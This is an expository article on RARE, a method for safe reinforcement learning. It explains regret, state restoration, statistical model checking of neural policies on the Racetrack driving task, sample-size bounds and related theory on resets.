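# Regret and state restoration in safe reinforcement learning

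## Background: safe learning, two kinds of regret, and restored states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also deals with the harm an agent can do during or after training, such as crashing a car or giving the wrong dose of insulin. A good average score can hide severe failures in a few situations that the agent seldom meets.

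Two tools address this weakness. Regret measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. State restoration returns the agent to a situation from earlier in its training, so that it can practise there or researchers can test it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a framework called RARE, short for "regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning".

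### A car on a grid

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

Most of the work on RARE uses a driving game called Racetrack, which began as a pen-and-paper game. Müller (2022) describes it in full in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*. The state is the car's position on a grid map together with its velocity. At each step the agent chooses one of nine actions, changing the horizontal and vertical velocity by −1, 0 or +1 each, and the car then moves by the new velocity. The road is slippery, so the chosen acceleration has a fixed probability of doing nothing. An episode begins at the starting line and ends when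 the car crosses the goal line, hits a wall or uses up 100 steps. Reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a wall earns −20, and every other step earns 0.

The car's velocity makes this harder. A car at speed 5 that brakes at every step still rolls 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops. If a wall is eight cells ahead and there is no room to swerve, a crash is already certain, even though the agent has not yet received any bad reward.

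A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ. Racetrack uses γ = 0.99, so a goal on the thirtieth step is worth about 75 instead of 100. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

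The optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and $v^*(s)$ stands for that value.

On a small map a program could keep a table with one entry per state. The largest Racetrack map in the RARE experiments has up to 299,008 states, and a second test environment, a grid world with moving obstacles, has about 30 billion. Neural networks take the place of the table. Deep Q-learning, the algorithm on which Gros and colleagues built RARE, trains a network to predict the Q-value of each state and action, meaning the expected return of taking that action and following the policy from then on. The policy simply picks the action with the highest prediction. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, an update moves the prediction for the chosen action towards

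$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The algorithm stores its past steps in a large replay buffer and draws random batches from it for these updates. RARE has one variant that changes where episodes start and another that changes which stored steps the algorithm draws most often.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning good policies where it matters to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, ask for safety "during training and deployment". The change from "and/or" to "and" matters because many methods provide safety in only one of the two phases.

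An agent that learns in the real world needs to be safe during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly, and it treats safety as more than another reward term because violations can be both rare and catastrophic. Staying safe is difficult because a learning agent does not yet know what its actions do. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every interaction is therefore a kind of exploration that may end in disaster.

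A car in a simulator can crash thousands of times during training and waste only computing time, so only the finished policy's behavior matters. Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, ranks the safety of the finished agent above safety during training, because a failure in an insulin pump or a car on the road can kill someone.

RARE addresses safety only at deployment. During training, it deliberately sends the agent back to places where it crashes, which would be reckless with a physical car. Its inventors call it safe in the sense that the trained policy should fail less often.

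### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

A policy with the highest expected return can still risk a very poor outcome. García and Fernández retell an example by Matthias Heger that compares two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but a worst case of 44 + 2γ. The second has an expected return of 310 + 2γ and never returns less than that. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first policy, which gains one point on average but has a worst case 266 points lower.

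Racetrack has a version of the same problem. Ignoring the discount, a policy that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes has an average return of 100p − 20(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds one sixth. A policy that crashes four times in five therefore scores higher than one that never moves. The problem lies in the rewards rather than the algorithm, because the values 100 and −20 set a trade-off between arriving and crashing that nobody would want on a real road. This is a good reason to measure the probability of reaching the goal separately, and RARE can use either that probability or the return as its measure.

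García and Fernández divide the remedies into two groups, and later authors still use this division. Methods in one group change the objective. They may maximise the worst-case return, weigh the return against a measure of risk such as its variance, or maximise the return subject to a constraint. A few use criteria from finance, such as value-at-risk. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, the constrained version has since become the most common formalism. It assigns unsafe behaviour a separate cost and limits the expected total cost.

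The other group leaves the objective unchanged and changes how the agent explores. Some of these methods use outside knowledge: earlier data to initialize the agent, demonstrations to imitate, or a teacher who intervenes with advice. Others use a measure of risk to guide the choice of actions, which García and Fernández call risk-directed exploration. They admit that the two groups overlap, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently.

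Gros and colleagues classify RARE as risk-directed exploration and coin a subtype for it, "risk-confronting exploration". The fit is loose because the survey describes changes to exploration as a way of avoiding actions that lead to catastrophe, while RARE seeks out the states in which catastrophe is likely. They argue that a method that avoids danger must be able to recognise it, and that an agent that also has to learn to do this may wrongly close off parts of the map that a good policy would need. This argument is sound for a simulator but does not apply to a robot that must not crash.

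RARE also leaves the objective unchanged, for a reason that goes back to its precursor. Müller noted that agents that train towards an explicit safety objective often perform poorly because the objective becomes too hard to optimise.

### Sparse rewards

A reward is sparse when nearly every step earns zero. Safety goals tend to produce sparse rewards because the agent receives a positive reward for reaching the goal, a strongly negative one for entering an unsafe state, and nothing in between to indicate whether it is getting closer to the goal.

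An untrained driver on a long Racetrack map accelerates at random and hits a wall within a few steps. After a thousand such episodes, it has received the crash reward of −20 many times but has never received the reward of 100 for reaching the goal. The best conclusion it can draw from that experience is that the car should stand still, because a reward of 0 is better than −20. Only an episode that happens to reach the goal can correct this conclusion, and such an episode is very unlikely on a long, winding map.

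The standard exploration rule does not help much. In deep Q-learning, the agent usually takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best, and ε shrinks during training. In the Racetrack experiments of Gros and colleagues, ε starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.999 per episode to a floor of 0.05, so it reaches the floor after about 3,000 of the 100,000 training episodes. From then on the agent takes a random action only one time in twenty, whether or not it has found the goal. Every episode also begins at the starting line, so the replay buffer fills with experience from the early part of the track. On the map they use as an illustration, deep Q-learning's final policy reached the goal only half the time.

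The same problem had come up earlier in video games. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the algorithms of the day performed poorly on the Atari games *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, even those that gave the agent a bonus for curiosity. RARE's state restoration comes from Go-Explore, the algorithm they developed to address this.

### Two quantities called regret

Per-state regret compares the current policy with the optimal one from a single state:

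$$\text{Regret}(s) = v^*(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

Suppose a car in a wide bend reaches the goal with probability 0.7, where a perfect driver would manage 0.95. The regret there is 0.25. In a narrow, icy alley, the same car succeeds half the time, and a perfect driver could do no better. The alley is more dangerous, but its regret is zero, so further practice there is wasted. A method that trains where performance is worst will train in the alley, while one that trains where regret is highest will train in the bend. (This example measures value as a probability of success, which RARE permits.) The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the regret of a whole policy the same way, averaged over the task's starting states.

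Calculating regret exactly requires $v^*$, how well a perfect driver does from each state, which researchers generally don't know. The thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that nobody can know the true regret without an oracle, so any practical method has to use a substitute. RARE uses the best performance it has measured so far in or near the state.

Cumulative regret belongs to a different branch of the literature, the theory of learning algorithms. It adds up what the learner loses over an entire training run. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, write it as

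$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \right)$$

where K is the number of episodes, $s_1^k$ is the state in which episode k begins, and $\pi_k$ is the policy that the learner follows in that episode. The subscript 1 marks the value from the first step onwards. Each term in the sum is a per-state regret, apart from the discounting, so it is easy to see how the two came to share a name. They even share a reference: for their per-state definition Gros and colleagues cite Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about the cumulative kind.

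Theorists prove upper limits on cumulative regret. For problems small enough to list every state in a table, Zamir and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{H^3 S A K}$$

once K is large enough. Here H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Up to a constant factor no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Because the total grows only with the square root of K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and a hundred times as many episodes cut it to a tenth.

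By a rough calculation, such a bound would be of little use on Racetrack. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no learner can lose more than HK in total. Ignoring constants, the bound drops below this trivial limit only when K exceeds H × S × A. For the largest Racetrack map, that is 100 × 299,008 × 9, or about 270 million episodes, and Gros and colleagues trained for 100,000. General-purpose bounds of this kind are too loose to be useful even on problems of this modest size, which makes it easier to understand why RARE uses an estimate instead.

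A bound on cumulative regret also does not distinguish between a few severe mistakes and many small ones, as Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) observed in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. Their example is drug treatment, where rare grave complications and frequent mild side effects can add up to the same total. Because the permitted total keeps growing with the number of episodes, even an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

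Estimating per-state regret does not bound cumulative regret. Each estimate describes one policy at one pause in training. On Racetrack, RARE pauses every 10,000 episodes and does not track the reward the agent loses in between. The estimate also depends on a guess at $v^*$, and where that guess is too low, the estimate understates the true regret. RARE's estimate is useful for deciding where to train next, but it is measured on one problem during training, while a regret bound is proved before training for every problem of a given size.

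### Going back to an earlier state

State restoration means putting the environment back into a state that the agent visited earlier and continuing from there. In Racetrack, this only requires setting the car's position and velocity. Restoration is valid because of the Markov property. The future depends only on the present state, so a restored car has the same prospects as one that drove there. Ecoffet and colleagues built Go-Explore on this idea. The program stores the states it has visited, returns to a promising one without exploring on the way, and then explores from it. The agent therefore doesn't have to rely on luck to reach a position deep in the game again.

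Researchers at Saarland University in Germany combined regret with state restoration. From 2021, Timo Gros and others there paused training at intervals to measure the policy, then focused further training on the places where it did badly. Their method could start the agent only in the task's own initial states, so it worked well only if those covered most of the map. In his 2022 bachelor's thesis, Müller removed this restriction by storing visited states as extra starting points. Gros, Müller, Daniel Höller and Verena Wolf then added regret in RARE, which they presented in 2024 at a workshop of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling. They aimed to make agents less brittle in safety-critical tasks by concentrating training where the policy could still improve most.

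RARE estimates regret and uses restored states in two ways. During a pause in training, it evaluates the policy by running repeated simulations from each stored state, with a stated limit on the statistical error. When training resumes, it starts new episodes from those states as well as from the task's own initial states. Go-Explore also restarts from stored states, but it favours those visited least often, regardless of how safely the agent performs there.

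## Measuring a policy's safety from a chosen state

RARE tests its policy by simulation because the policy is a neural network with several thousand weights, and nobody can tell from those weights how often the car will crash. The tests use deep statistical model checking (DSMC), which Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) describe in full and try out on Racetrack in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*.

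### From a network to a success rate

DSMC first freezes the network, so that it stops learning and takes no random exploratory actions. In a Markov decision process, the chance of reaching the goal depends on which actions the agent picks. Once a fixed policy picks all of them, the slippery road is the only source of uncertainty, and the process becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The chance of reaching the goal from a given state is then a definite number.

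The simulator then puts the car into the chosen state, and the policy drives until the car reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of steps. A run that reaches the goal counts as 1 and any other run as 0. The simulator puts the car back into the same state and repeats the drive with fresh random slips. The average over all the runs, $\hat{p}$, estimates the true probability p of reaching the goal from that state. The runs stop once

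$$P(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon) < \kappa$$

where ε is the largest error that the user will tolerate and κ is the accepted chance of a larger one. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and κ to 0.05. If they report a success rate of 0.80, they have 95% confidence that the true rate lies between 0.79 and 0.81.

On small maps, probabilistic model checking can calculate the exact probability from a complete list of states and transitions, but that list soon becomes too large for a computer's memory. A simulation needs to store only the current state. To test how far this advantage extends, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues divided each cell of a Racetrack map called Barto-big into ever smaller squares, until the task had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly grew, but the time per cell grew linearly with the size of the map because the drives got longer.

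Measuring a policy's performance reliably requires simulations separate from training. Most papers instead judge an agent by its training curve, which plots the recent average return against training time. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) checked such curves in *PyDSMC* by measuring the policy separately after each learning step, on Racetrack and several other tasks. The training curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval of the separate measurement. The two also peaked at different times, so choosing the agent at the peak of its training curve would have given a substantially worse one than the best available. The curve includes the agent's exploratory actions, and the policy keeps changing while the average accumulates. The curve was good enough in a few cases, but these can't be identified without the separate measurement.

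A second advantage of simulation is that the user can measure quantities other than the reward. In one grid world with moving obstacles, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues found an agent with a poor average return of 0.14. It reached the goal in 49% of runs and practically never hit an obstacle, and its episodes lasted 112 steps on average. Together these figures show that the agent often stands still until time runs out. Its collision rate alone would have made it look perfectly safe, which is why, in the work on RARE, the probability of reaching the goal is preferred to the probability of not crashing.

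### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is enough whatever the true success rate. For n independent runs, each scored between 0 and 1, it limits the chance of a large error:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The runs are independent because each one starts from the same restored state with new random slips. Setting the right-hand side equal to κ and solving for n gives

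$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For κ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, or about 3.69. An error limit of ε = 0.05 then requires 738 runs, and ε = 0.01 requires 18,445. Because ε is squared, an error limit five times smaller takes 25 times as many runs. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra runs. With ε = 0.05, lowering κ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of runs from 738 to only 1,060.

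The formula does not include the number of states, which is why the much larger versions of Barto-big needed hardly any more runs per cell.

When the measure is the return instead of a probability, the formula gains a factor for the range of possible values:

$$n = \frac{(b-a)^2 \ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns. On Racetrack, RARE's rewards keep the return between −20 and 100, and Gros and colleagues accept an error of 4 during training. This requires 1,660 runs per state, more than twice as many as estimating the probability of success.

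### When the tools really stop

Hoeffding's formula gives a number of runs that is sufficient for any policy, but a tool that checks the results as they come in can often stop much earlier. DSMC uses a statistical model checker called modes, which offers several stopping rules. One of them, the Okamoto bound, gives the same fixed number of runs as Hoeffding's inequality when estimating a probability. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues do not state which rule they used, but their number of runs varied between cells and between policies, which would not happen with a fixed count.

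The variation followed a pattern that they call "easy-hard-easy". A barely trained policy crashes nearly every time and a well-trained one nearly always arrives, so a few runs settle the matter in both cases. The expensive policies are the half-trained ones, which crash on some runs and arrive on others. The usual approximation by a normal distribution gives the same pattern. It needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

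runs for 95% confidence, and p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

PyDSMC, a Python tool from 2025, makes the choice of rule explicit. It works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, whereas modes needs a formal model of the task. The user can set the number of runs and get the resulting error limit, or set the error limit and have the tool determine the number of runs. In the second case, PyDSMC by default uses the normal approximation and continues until the interval is narrow enough, a rule due to Chow and Robbins. It also measures error relative to the estimate by default, so ε = 0.05 means 5% of the estimated success rate, not five percentage points.

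These settings greatly change the number of runs. The table gives that number for ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.05 at three true success rates. The second row uses the Clopper–Pearson rule, an exact method for probabilities. PyDSMC calculates the count for this rule in advance by assuming that p is 0.5.

| Stopping rule | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, within 0.05 | 738 | 738 | 738 |
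| Clopper–Pearson, within 0.05 | about 400 | about 400 | about 400 |
| Chow–Robbins, within 0.05 | 73 | 385 | 73 |
| Chow–Robbins, within 5% of p (PyDSMC's default) | about 29,200 | 1,537 | 81 |

For a good policy, an adaptive rule needs about a tenth as many runs as a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality. PyDSMC's default would be poorly suited to finding weak spots, because most of its runs would go to states where the policy almost always fails, and it isn't useful there to distinguish a 5% success rate from 5.2%.

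The saving also weakens the guarantee. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, for every distribution the method covers. The normal approximation is not sound, since it reaches that level only on average over different values of p. Suppose a car crashes on average once in fifty drives. The chance that the first 20 drives all succeed is about 67%. If they do, a tool that checked at that point would find no variation in the results, calculate an interval of zero width and stop, reporting a crash probability of zero.

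Checking less often reduces this risk but does not remove it. In one published test of PyDSMC, an agent had to drive a car out of a valley. The agent succeeded in all of the first 1,000 runs, after which the tool treated the success rate as settled and reported an interval from 1.0 to 1.0. But 1,000 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

PyDSMC also offers sound methods, but they usually need more runs. In the grid world where the agent often stood still, the sound rule took 249,000 runs to measure the discounted return to within 2.5% of its value. By a rough calculation from the published mean and spread, the normal approximation would have needed about 14,000. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues keep the unsound methods as the default because those are standard in the field and require few runs, but they recommend the sound ones for safety-critical uses,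 which are what RARE is meant for.

Gros and colleagues state RARE's error limits but not its stopping rule. They did not use PyDSMC, whose developers list its integration into RARE as future work. The 738 runs from Hoeffding's bound are therefore best read as the number needed to be certain that RARE's stated guarantee holds, and Gros and colleagues may have used fewer.

### What one evaluation stage costs

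An evaluation stage repeats this measurement for every state in RARE's archive of visited states. On a Racetrack map called Maze, the archive holds 151 states. At 738 runs per state, one stage takes 111,438 simulated episodes, not counting those from the task's own initial states. That is about eleven times the 10,000 training episodes between stages, and all the stages of a full training run would add roughly a million episodes.

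The number of simulated episodes depends mainly on the archive size. The largest map, with 292 archived states, requires about 215,000 episodes per stage, while the MiniGrid task, with 17, requires about 12,500. An adaptive rule would require far fewer. If the policy succeeded 95% of the time from all 151 states on Maze, Chow and Robbins's rule would finish a stage in about 11,000 episodes, roughly as many as the agent trains for between stages.

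A simulated episode takes less computation than a training episode because the network only chooses actions and does not learn from them. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues report 1 to 4 milliseconds per call to the network. At 1 millisecond per call and 30 steps per episode, 111,438 episodes take about 56 minutes on a single processor. Episodes can run in parallel, so a cluster would shorten this to a few minutes.

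These figures are why RARE allows an error of 0.05 during training and uses 0.01 only for the final test. At the stricter limit, one stage on Maze would take 2.8 million episodes. Testing every cell of a map at high precision takes even more computation. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues used 158,377 hours of processing time, about 18 years, to study the enlarged Barto-big maps.

The guarantee also applies to each state separately. With κ = 0.05, each of the 151 estimates has up to a 5% chance of missing by more than ε, so as many as seven or eight of them could be wrong in a single stage. To make all 151 estimates hold at once with 95% confidence, one can divide the allowed chance of error among them:

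$$n = \frac{\ln(2 \cdot 151/0.05)}{2 \cdot 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}742$$

That is 2.4 times the original number of runs, or about 263,000 episodes per stage. The increase is modest because the required number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

How much this matters depends on the stopping rule. Hoeffding's count of 738 runs keeps the chance of a large error well below 5%. Even for a policy that succeeds half the time, the estimate is off by more than 0.05 in only about 0.7% of cases, or about one state in 151. With an adaptive rule that stops at 385 runs, the chance is the full 5%. A few wrong estimates do little harm when they are used to direct training, since the agent only practises slightly too much or too little from a few states. The correction matters for a claim that the policy is safe from every tested state.

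### What the guarantee leaves out

A DSMC result applies to one state, one version of the network and one simulator. The Maze map has up to 155,136 states, and the archive contains fewer than one in a thousand of them. A simulated drive passes through many other states on its way to the goal, but their dangers count towards the result only as often as the policy visits them. The heat maps of Gros, Hermanns and colleagues color each cell of the map by the policy's success rate when the car starts there at a standstill. They therefore don't show the success rate for a car that enters the same cell at speed 5.

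The result also stops applying once training resumes, because the network changes. On Barto-big, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues compared one network after 70,000 and after 90,000 training episodes. The average return and the overall probability of reaching the goal had both risen slightly, but in one area near the start of the track, the later network's success rate had dropped below 0.25. A certificate for the earlier network would not have covered this drop. It was not visible in the training curve either, where the later network appeared to be the best of the whole run.

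Errors in the simulator are harder to detect, because every simulated drive shares them. The same researchers trained a policy on a road where the chosen acceleration failed 20% of the time and then tested it at 50%. They used probabilistic model checking to calculate the best success rate that any policy could achieve on the more slippery road. The trained policy came close to that rate near the goal line but fell well short elsewhere. A narrow confidence interval around the simulated success rate therefore doesn't show that the policy will succeed as often on a real road that is more slippery than the simulated one.

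Testing can miss rare failures even when everything else is done correctly. Suppose a car completes all 738 drives without a crash. If its true crash rate were q, the probability of that result would be $(1-q)^{738}$, which stays above 5% for any q up to about 0.4%. The car could therefore still crash once in 250 drives. That rate may be acceptable for a delivery robot in an empty warehouse, but a car that makes several trips a day would crash every few months. Ruling out a crash rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would require about 30,000 consecutive drives without a crash from each state.

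### Importance splitting

Restoring states can avoid this problem. Importance splitting estimates the chance of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into stages that are each fairly common. It then restarts simulations from the states in which earlier runs completed a stage.

For a car, a useful scale is the number of cells left over if the driver brakes now, meaning the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose that the car crashes in 1 of 10,000 drives, and that one can set four levels on this scale, the last of which is the crash itself, so that a car at one level reaches the next with a probability of 0.1. The simulator first runs many drives from the chosen state and stops each one when it reaches level one or ends safely. About a tenth reach level one, and the simulator stores the exact states in which they did so. It then starts a new batch of drives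 from those stored states and records how many reach level two. After four batches, the estimated chance of a crash is the product of the four fractions:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

Splitting needs fewer drives because the squared relative errors of the four fractions approximately add. With m drives per level, each fraction has a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1m), or 9/m, so their product has one of about 36/m. A relative error of 10% means a squared error of 0.01, so each level needs 3,600 drives and the whole estimate needs 14,400. These are partial drives that stop at the next level or when the danger has passed. Ordinary simulation with n drives has a squared relative error of about 1/(0.0001n), so it needs a million complete drives for the same accuracy, about 70 times as many.

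This calculation assumes a favourable case, in which all the stored states at one level carry about the same risk and there are enough different ones. Drives restarted from the same few states tend to end the same way. The calculation also depends on a good scale. If the car can also crash in a way the scale does not register, such as spinning out at low speed far from any wall, few of the restarted drives will end that way and the estimate will usually be too low.

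Gros and colleagues mention importance splitting as a relative of RARE's state restoration but consider a direct comparison difficult, because splitting assumes knowledge of the state space and RARE does not. Splitting needs only a score for how close each state is to failure, which an engineer can often write for a car on a map. For a robot that sees the world through a camera, nobody may know how to write that score, and the objection holds in that case. RARE does not use splitting in its own measurements, so its evaluation stages find states where the policy fails often but can easily miss states where it fails once in a thousand drives.

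### Directing training with the measurements

The original DSMC tested only finished networks. In 2021, the Saarland group introduced evaluation stages, which apply it during training, and *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros et al., 2023) describes an extended version. On Racetrack, the agent first trains for 10,000 episodes without any check. Training then pauses for an evaluation stage, and further stages follow at intervals of 10,000 episodes. With ten stages, training totals 110,000 episodes.

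The method divides the task's initial states into regions and tests one representative state from each. On Racetrack, every free cell of the map is a region, and the car starts there with zero velocity. DSMC gives each region an evaluation value E between 0 and 1. A probability of success can be used as E directly, but a return must first be rescaled so that the lowest possible return becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

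One of the two feedback rules changes where episodes begin. It is called evaluation-based initial distribution, or EID, and RARE-ID later inherited it. The probability of starting in region $J_i$ becomes

$$p(J_i) = \frac{(1 - E(J_i) + \varepsilon_p)\,\beta(J_i)}{\sum_j (1 - E(J_j) + \varepsilon_p)\,\beta(J_j)}$$

where $\beta(J_i)$ is the region's share of starts in the original task and $\varepsilon_p$ is a small constant, set to 0.2. Take a map with two regions that are equally likely at first. If the car succeeds 95% of the time from one and 45% of the time from the other, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and three quarters of the new episodes start in the harder region.

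The constant $\varepsilon_p$ was missing from the 2021 version. Without it, the easier region in this example would receive only 8% of the starts, and a region with a perfect score would receive none. The agent could then forget how to drive there, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Gros and colleagues report that adding the constant made training more stable.

The other rule leaves the starts alone and changes which stored steps the algorithm learns from. Evaluation-based prioritized replay, or EPR, labels each step in the replay buffer with the region in which its episode began. After each evaluation stage, it gives the step a priority of

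$$\delta = (1 - E(J_i) + \varepsilon_p)^{\alpha}$$

and the algorithm draws steps in proportion to their priorities. The exponent α controls how strongly the priorities count, and with α = 0 all steps would be equally likely. An older method, prioritized experience replay, favours steps where the network's prediction was furthest off. EPR instead favours steps from episodes that began where the policy performs badly, whether or not the network predicted them well. A step can therefore get a high priority merely because its episode began in a bad place, even if the step itself was easy. EPR works only with algorithms that have a replay buffer, while EID can be added to any reinforcement learning algorithm.

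Both rules let the measure differ from the reward. The agent can still learn from a usable signal, such as a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash, while the evaluation stages measure the probability of reaching the goal. This gives the designer some influence over the property that matters without having to train the agent on it directly.

An earlier experiment gave good reason to expect that the choice of starting states would matter. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues trained one agent from the starting line of a ring-shaped map and another from random cells. The first agent took until about episode 17,000 to reach the goal, while the second reached it almost immediately. The first agent's first successful route happened to go around the bottom of the ring, and it ignored the top half from then on.

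The 2023 experiments use three Racetrack maps: Barto-big, Maze and River. Maze and River contain dead ends, where a car has to drive away from the goal before approaching it. Acceleration fails 10% of the time on Maze and half the time on the other two maps. The baseline is deep Q-learning, with and without prioritized experience replay.

Evaluation stages made the policies perform more evenly across the map. When the stages measured the return, the variance between cells fell by up to about 40% compared with the baselines, most clearly on Maze, and the average return improved slightly. The 2021 version had reported a reduction of up to about 50%. When the stages measured the probability of reaching the goal, it rose on Maze and River, mostly more in the dead ends than elsewhere, but not on Barto-big, which has a simpler layout. Counts of where the agent trained on River support the intended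 explanation. Plain deep Q-learning spread its training fairly evenly, while both new rules concentrated it on the difficult parts.

The benefit of EID depended on the learning algorithm. With dueling deep Q-learning, a variant that uses a different network architecture, the average over the whole Maze map hardly changed, but results in the dead ends clearly improved. With an actor-critic method, which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them, the baseline could reach the goal only from nearby cells. EID enlarged that area, but the agent still failed from most of the map. Evidently, more practice in the right places is not enough if the agent learns too little from it. In MiniGrid, with six moving obstacles, the gains were again largest in the narrow passages and far from the goal, although EID combined with dueling deep Q-learning slightly lowered the success rate over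 the whole grid.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs for each method, whereas the 2021 version reported averages. Reinforcement learning results vary widely from run to run, and the best run shows what a method can achieve but not how often it does. The comparison also gave every method the same number of training episodes without counting those simulated in evaluation stages. Barto-big has 30 by 33 cells, some of them walls, so at 738 episodes per cell a single evaluation stage could take up to 730,000 episodes. These episodes do not train the network, but they take computing time that a baseline could have used for more training. It is unknown whether evaluation stages would still outperform the baselines with equal computing time.

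The method also relies on its representative states being typical of their regions. This is guaranteed on Racetrack, where each region contains exactly one initial state. In MiniGrid, a region covers every direction the agent may face and every arrangement of the obstacles, so a sampled state may be much easier or harder than the rest.

The method depends on widely spread initial states, but this was not apparent in these experiments because the car could start from any free cell. With only the usual starting line, EID could only shift episodes between cells on that line. Gros and colleagues acknowledged that their rules do not carry over directly to a task with a single initial state. RARE's archived states fill this gap.

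## Storing and restoring states

An archive of visited states gives the agent more places to practise and makes distant goals far easier to find. A small example shows how much easier.

### A corridor of 20 states

Suppose an agent has to walk through a corridor of 20 states. In each state, one of two actions moves it to the next state and the other ends the episode. The only reward lies at the far end. An agent that picks its actions at random needs 20 correct choices in a row, which happens with probability

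$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

It therefore needs about a million episodes to get through once. Half of them end at the very first step.

If the agent can restore the furthest state it has reached, each try is a single action from there, which succeeds half the time. The agent then needs two tries per state on average, or 40 tries for the whole 20-state corridor. A 40-state corridor would take 80 tries on average, while random play from the start would need about a trillion episodes.

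Another remedy is for the agent to remember which action worked in each state, walk back along the known route and try something new only at the end. In this corridor that would take about 125 actions in total, which is still a small number, but it works only if the agent can walk back reliably. If it still takes a random action one time in twenty, as deep Q-learning does on Racetrack even late in training, it reaches the last of 20 states in 62% of attempts and the last of 100 states in only 8%. Noise in the environment has a similar effect. If even the correct action ends the episode one time in ten, an agent that always chooses correctly reaches the twentieth state in about 14% of attempts. A restored agent starts there every time, so saved states help most when the route is long and the agent is likely to fail along the way, as on Racetrack.

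### What theory proves about resets

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) study this advantage mathematically in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*. At the start of each episode, their learner may reset the simulator to any state it has already visited, but no others. RARE works under the same restriction. They ask how many episodes the learner needs before the expected return of its final policy is within ε of the optimum.

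Good algorithms don't need resets for a corridor that fits into a table. The theory concerns problems that are too large for a table, where the learner has to pick a value function from a given class, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent. An algorithm called SimGolf succeeds on these problems, assuming that the class contains the optimal Q-function and that the problem has a low "coverability" coefficient C. This coefficient means that, for some fixed mix of states and actions, no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the mix does. In the corridor, C is at most 4 at every step, because the agent is either still walking or already out, with two actions in each case.

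SimGolf uses resets to distinguish wrong predictions from chance. A learner checks a value function by comparing its prediction for a state with the reward plus the prediction one step later. For example, a car entering a turn on a slippery road might crash half the time and receive −20, and otherwise reach a state worth 90. Without discounting, the correct value is 35. A single drive ends in either 90 or −20, both 55 away from 35, so the correct prediction appears to have a squared error of 3,025. If the learner restores the state and repeats the step 100 times, it can compare 35 with the average outcome, and the expected squared error drops to about 30. Earlier algorithms without resets needed much stronger assumptions about the class of functions to remove this noise.

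The number of episodes that SimGolf needs grows, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

$$\frac{H^5\, C^2 \log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where H is the length of an episode, $|\mathcal{Q}|$ the number of functions in the class and δ the accepted chance of failure. The number of states does not appear, which matters for a robot that sees the world through a camera. Its images may contain drifting clouds and other changes that it cannot influence, so it hardly ever sees the same image twice. As Mhammedi and colleagues show, resets make a general version of this problem solvable for the first time with a reasonable number of samples.

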